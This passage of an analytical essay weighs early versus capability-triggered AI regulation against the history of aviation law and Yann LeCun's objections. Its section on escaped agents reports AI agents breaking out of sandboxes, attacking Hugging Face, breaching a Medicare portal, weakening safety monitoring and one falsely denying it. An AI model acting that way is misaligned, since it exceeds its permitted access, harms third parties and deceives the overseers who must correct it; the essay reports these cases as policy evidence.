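The US government has so far relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Such a promise can help a company that already wants to be careful, but it does little about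 the prisoner's dilemma unless somebody can check whether rivals are keeping it and penalize those that aren't.

Industry calls for restraint also deserve some suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the commercial race but noted that Anthropic was winning it. A company in the lead could benefit if everyone slowed down. This again raises the worry about regulatory capture, which seems a good reason to keep companies from drafting or enforcing the rules. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, since the same companies would then make the decisions.

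### Transparency, testing or a ban

Bengio mostly proposes oversight. He called SB 1047 a "light touch" first step that relied on developers to assess their own risks and carry out basic safety tests. In the same article, he wrote that companies must not "grade their own homework". The two statements are somewhat at odds, although the bill also provided for outside audits.

In his longer essay, he doubts that rigid rules can keep up with AI and prefers laws that state principles and let a regulator adapt them, as he thinks American law does for the Federal Aviation Administration. Private nonprofit organisations could compete to design better tests, so governments would not have to build all the expertise themselves. He suggests putting independent scientists and civil society representatives on AI companies' boards, and he wants treaties, perhaps enforced through chips that run only approved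 code.

The treaty proposal at issue in LeCun's exchange with Fukuyama is much stricter. Fukuyama shared it, but Andrea Miotti, founder of the nonprofit ControlAI, wrote it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) calls for the United States to ban developing superintelligence at home and then form a coalition of countries that do the same. Members would verify one another's compliance and use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Miotti thinks this is enforceable for now because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company makes the machines needed to make them, and satellites can see the largest data centres. He warns that better algorithms and chips could make the necessary resources too small to monitor within a few years.

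These measures require very different amounts of knowledge. A government can impose a transparency duty knowing little more than which companies train the largest models. For required tests, someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous and find a reliable way to detect them. LeCun's objection that nobody has a design is therefore weak against transparency duties and stronger against a detailed safety standard.

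A ban on developing superintelligence needs a line that inspectors can recognise, and that line has to be drawn before superintelligence exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Under this strongest form of research regulation, officials would have to judge which advances are dangerous before seeing where they lead, and they could easily stop harmless or valuable work. LeCun's jet comparison is most persuasive against this kind of proposal. Miotti answers that the alternative is worse, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) he urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

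### Rules that wait for a capability

A middle course is to write the rules now but have them take effect only when AI reaches a specified capability. For example, a law might require strict security and outside approval for release only once a model can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help. Research below that level could continue freely, and lawmakers would not have to guess when the danger will arrive.

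Amodei's outline for American legislation comes close to this. It includes risk assessments, testing, audits, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an international version, a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. LeCun's demand for a design that could match a cat is also a rough trigger, but neither he nor anyone else has specified who would decide that a design had met that standard, or what should happen next.

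Every trigger depends on someone measuring the capability in time, and that is its weak point. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development when necessary. A trigger needs both. If a test finds nothing, the model may lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. The model may also improve between tests. Bengio thinks that AI able to do AI research could go from human level to superintelligence within months, in which case an annual audit might miss the change.

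Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay. Amodei proposes giving outside experts the same kind of continuous access as employees, so they can examine training as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The public also needs a way to judge the measurements, because outside researchers can't tell whether a secret threshold is in the right place. In August 2026 the White House decided to keep its framework for vetting frontier models secret from everyone except a select group of companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

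Lawmakers could allow for late measurement by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. The rules would then burden the developers of some harmless models, so a low trigger has some of the disadvantages of regulating early. Even so, a trigger seems better than waiting, because the law and the inspectors would already be in place when the evidence arrived.

### When early rules pay

A calculation helps show where the two sides differ. Let p be the chance that the danger is real and H the harm it would do without any rules. Early rules would avert a share e of that harm, and late rules a share l. The expected advantage of acting early is then p × H × (e − l). Early rules are worthwhile if this advantage outweighs their extra drawbacks, including any useful research they prevent.

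The numbers in the following table are invented. In each case p is 0.1, H is 1,000 and the extra cost of early rules is 15, so the expected harm without rules is 100.

| Case | e | l | Advantage of early rules | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late rules still work fairly well | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | Wait |
| Harm is irreversible, so late rules avert nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | Act early |
| Harm is irreversible, but early rules are badly aimed | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | Wait |

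Irreversible harm does not always justify early rules. It makes them worthwhile in the second case, but in the third, where the danger is just as great, lawmakers know too little to write good rules, and LeCun's advice is right. A cheaper rule could still be worth having in the third case. A reporting duty that cost 2 and averted only 5% of the irreversible harm would have an advantage of 5.

The chance of danger matters as much as the quality of the rules. In the second case, early rules are no longer worthwhile when p falls below 0.05. LeCun's estimate is close to zero, so he would wait in all three cases. Bengio cites a survey published in December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. With a harm that large, even a small probability can justify burdensome rules, provided they would reduce the risk.

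*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a more productive new one that may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and after a disaster some sectors may be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman found that adoption should usually be gradual. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more is at stake while the danger remains uncertain. Companies that don't bear all of the damage themselves adopt too quickly, and a uniform rule for all sectors generally can't fully correct this.

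Their result supports regulating before the evidence is complete, but it concerns the use of a technology rather than research on it, so it fits Ng's preference for rules on applications better than it fits a ban on training. The result also depends on the basic model's assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes. LeCun thinks they learn mainly by building and using the technology. To the extent that he is right, slower adoption also means slower learning, which would be a reason to adopt AI sooner in sectors where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

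## Testing the comparison against aviation and today's AI

### Air law before the jet

In April 2023 Elon Musk, who had just signed the letter asking for a pause, argued with LeCun on Twitter about who had made flying safe. LeCun wrote that people who fear AI are not afraid of flying "because engineers have made airliners very safe". According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Draws Startling Parallel Between AI And Airplane Crashes*, Musk replied that planes often crashed until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped manufacturers and airlines from cutting corners on safety. LeCun answered that "it took 50 years" to get that far, and that nobody yet had even a blueprint for human-level AI.

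Fifty years is about right for the FAA itself, which Congress created in 1958, 55 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. But governments had started regulating aircraft much earlier.

By 1925, scheduled flights had carried paying passengers between London and Paris for more than five years. Around the start of that year, Time reported that 37 people had died on those routes since they opened. On British and Dutch airlines, one passenger had died for every 2.7 million passenger-miles over the previous three years.

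These airlines already worked under safety law. From 1919 Britain required aircraft carrying paying passengers to have a certificate of airworthiness. The Paris Convention of the same year required such certificates for aircraft flying between its member countries, and licences for their pilots.

The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and in 1925 it still had no national policy on civil aviation, Downs writes in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Anyone could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, many aviation leaders wanted federal rules so that the public would trust flying, while opponents distrusted government interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it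 be regulated by the government", though Downs thinks he exaggerated a little.

LeCun expects early rules to slow a technology down, but a joint committee of Hoover's department and the American Engineering Council partly blamed the slow growth of American civil aviation on a lack of rules. The industry lacked "a definite legal status", according to the committee's findings in the official survey *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. The committee wanted promotion as well as regulation, and the industry was about to receive government contracts to carry mail, so its growth after 1926 can't show that safety rules alone helped.

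President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The Act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and their major components, investigate accidents, and set up airways with navigation aids. Three days after the signing, Western Air Express became one of the first American airlines to offer regular passenger service, according to the FAA's chronology (2020).

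The first regulations followed on 31 December. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the lawyer who ran the new Aeronautics Branch, aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics needed licences. Anyone who failed to apply in time faced a $500 fine. Pilots also had to follow air traffic rules. The first design to receive a type certificate was a three-seat open biplane.

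Nobody involved thought they were writing the final rules for aviation. The joint committee wrote in its report that "Perfection cannot and will not be achieved" in a first law. By 2011 the federal regulations filled four volumes and more than 3,600 pages (Parks, 2011, *The first regulations*). Most of that detail could be written only after engineers had built the machines it covers, but aircraft already had to be certified before then.

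### What the accident figures show

It is hard to tell how many lives the 1926 Act saved because the main American statistical series, in Cambridge University Press' *Air, Series Df1112-1245*, start in 1926 or later, so there is no matching record from earlier years. The figures below come from different official counts, and the distances per accident calculated from them are approximate.

| Period | Type of flying | Miles flown per fatal accident | Source |
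|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | US Air Mail | 2.5 million | *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925* |
| July–December 1929 | US scheduled airlines | 1.1 million | Time |
| January–June 1932 | US airlines, counting only accidents that killed passengers | 4.1 million | *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933) |
| 1960 | US airlines | 66 million | Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* |
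| 1970 | US airlines | 336 million | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |

The first two rows don't fit Musk's argument well. The Air Mail had a better safety record in 1925, with no federal aviation law, than the airlines had three years after the Act. It had also improved a great deal on its own. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco*, three of its first 40 pilots died in crashes in 1919 and nine more in 1920, but in 1922 it went a year without a fatal accident. This looks like the iterative refinement LeCun describes. However, the Post Office ran the Air Mail and set standards for its own pilots and planes, so this is not an example of private companies regulating themselves.

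In late 1929, scheduled flights had roughly a third as many fatal accidents per mile as sightseeing trips and other casual flying. Federal inspectors may have helped, but airlines also had better aircraft, more experienced pilots and lit routes. Gattuso (2013) writes in *Airline Safety* that a crash can ruin an airline, which gives it a reason to be careful whatever the law requires. He also notes that airlines kept getting safer after Congress stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, though safety regulation stayed in place.

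Regulators could also hinder learning. Johnson recounts in a history held by NASA that the Aeronautics Branch investigated crashes from the start but at first kept its findings secret. That policy came under pressure in 1931, when a Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas and killed the football coach Knute Rockne. Engineers can only correct faults they know about, so unpublished findings are of limited use to the rest of the industry.

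The largest gains came later. Deaths per mile flown on American airlines fell by almost 90% between 1960 and 1970, as jets replaced piston-engined airliners and air traffic control improved. Worldwide, the risk fell from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to an MIT study reported by Fortune (2025). LeCun is right that this took decades of engineering. He could add that a law keeping jets out of service would probably have led to more deaths. But airlines made these gains under certification and accident investigation, so the gains are poor evidence that engineers would have done as well without regulators.

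### From the first patents to the jet airliner

LeCun's statement that turbojets had not been invented by 1930 is doubtful. Maxime Guillaume patented a turbojet in France in 1921, although nobody could have built a useful one then. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, filed his own patent in January 1930, after the British Air Ministry had consulted a turbine expert and turned his idea down. In Germany, Hans von Ohain separately developed a jet engine that powered the first jet aircraft in August 1939.

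This history creates a problem for the advice to wait for a credible design, because the people best placed to recognise Whittle's in 1930 did not. There were still nine years before a jet flew and more than twenty before one carried paying passengers, which was plenty of time to write rules. Nobody knows whether there would be as much time to write rules for AI after a credible design appeared.

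The British airline BOAC put the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, into service in May 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers modified the parts they suspected, and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. In April another Comet broke up near Naples and killed 21. The government then withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Researchers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water, raised and lowered the pressure inside until it split, and found that repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal.

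The Comet strongly supports LeCun's point about how engineers learn. It had met the standards of its day, and nobody in 1925 could have written a sensible test for fatigue in the pressurised cabin of a jet. But the government could ground the Comet by withdrawing its certificate, a power that existed before the jet engine was invented.

American regulators issued special performance rules for turbine-powered airliners in 1957. By then Boeing had been flying a prototype jet airliner for three years, but American airlines did not start carrying passengers on the Boeing 707 until October 1958. The detailed rules therefore came after the jet airliner had been designed but before it went on sale in large numbers. This supports LeCun's case against setting a detailed safety standard for a machine nobody can describe, but it is much weaker evidence against licensing, inspection or accident reporting,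 all of which aviation had before the jet.

LeCun was also wrong to describe 1925, in his May 2024 post, as a time before any aircraft could cross the Atlantic non-stop. John Alcock and Arthur Brown had flown from Newfoundland to Ireland in June 1919, in a converted bomber, in about 16 hours. The mistake only slightly weakens his argument, because their plane was far less capable than an airliner with hundreds of passengers. But people in 1925 had more reason to expect long-distance air travel than he suggested.

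### The AI that LeCun says is missing

Whether AI today is like aviation in 1925 depends on what the jet airliner stands for. For LeCun, it stands for a system that understands the physical world and learns about it as efficiently as an animal or a person. His tests for such a system in 2023 were learning to drive in 20 hours, filling a dishwasher and matching a cat's intelligence.

Machines can now do some of these tasks, but they learn them differently. Waymo's cars have carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020, and were already doing so when LeCun told Ng that fully self-driving cars did not exist. Their software learned from millions of miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, so they do not pass the 20-hour test. In 2025 the company Figure showed a robot loading a dishwasher, but it had trained on data for that job, and LeCun wants a robot that can handle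 a job it has not trained for.

LeCun gave his reasons for doubting LLMs in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive. He defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action the system might take. A system with a world model can try out sequences of actions in advance and pick one that reaches its goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. An LLM instead produces one word at a time. This works for language because the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each a probability, but nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video.

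LeCun's alternative, which he calls JEPA, is to train a system to ignore details it cannot predict. He compares this to the gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. He said current AI does not come close to animals in understanding the physical world or planning, and that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still needed.

In the same conversation he accepted that some systems built on LLMs search for answers by producing many candidates and rating them, but he called this a very primitive kind of search. It works best for computer programs and mathematical proofs, because a machine can check those and learn from its own attempts. On 12 October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that, apart from mathematics and software, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean).

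Those are two large exceptions. In November, as Understanding AI reported, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In software, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

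AI research may be becoming a third exception. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments for eight open-ended research tasks. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 human experts did on each task. Choosing an experiment requires predicting what an action is likely to reveal, which is close to the planning LeCun says LLMs lack. He could fairly reply that these experiments run on a computer and produce machine-readable scores. The result therefore does not refute his view of the physical world, but it makes it hard to accept his description of everything else as reproduction.

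His June 2023 forecast that developers would soon abandon LLMs has been less accurate. Three and a half years later, the leading chatbots and agents are still based on LLMs. LeCun can point out that the best systems are no longer pure LLMs because they now add search and automatic checking. That is a real change, but developers made it by building on LLMs. Contrary to his expectation, a reporting rule written for LLMs in 2023 would still cover the most capable systems today.

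LeCun's view of the safety of LLMs has changed too. In 2023 he thought they were not controllable, and Kahn reported his view that users might easily get around any guardrails. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. This uses his old comparison in a new way and seems to assume that somebody can already write those standards.

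### The agents that escaped

An AI system can break into a computer without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the best known of a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported.

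LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". OpenAI had meant to keep them in sandboxes, closed environments for running software safely, but LeCun called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". He said many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

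This is a plausible explanation of the attack, and it fits iterative refinement because engineers now know that the containment was poor and can improve it. But it undermines LeCun's prediction to reporters in Paris in 2023 that people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. The sandbox was supposed to be a safe place to find problems, but the 2026 attack started in one.

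Calling an accident preventable doesn't count against regulation either. Musk's point about the FAA was that companies sometimes skip precautions that would have prevented accidents, because precautions take time and money. If LeCun is right that many labs lack basic security skills, an outside inspector with a checklist might help, even without a theory of superintelligence.

Disclosures made after the interview appeared fit his explanation less well. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A stronger sandbox would limit the damage such an agent could do, but the false denial would remain unexplained.

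### What would change his mind

In June 2026 Rob Bensinger, who has long worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, asked LeCun what observation would change his mind. The question is useful because anyone who claims that regulation is premature should be able to say roughly when it no longer will be.

LeCun's other statements suggest two possible answers. One is evidence that a product causes real harm, which he told Ng would be a reason to withdraw it. The other is a credible design for a machine that learns as well as a cat. The second is a reasonable test of scientific progress but a poor test of danger, because an AI system could become very good at cyberattacks, or at improving other AI systems, while knowing less than a cat about how objects fall.

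LeCun's own work may also end the wait he recommends. At Meta's Paris event in 2023, he presented an early JEPA model for images, which Kahn described as the first step in his plan for safe superhuman intelligence. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AMI Labs is now building world models for industry. If LeCun considers that plan credible, by his own standard it is no longer too early to discuss how to make such a machine safe; otherwise, he still has to explain what the plan lacks.
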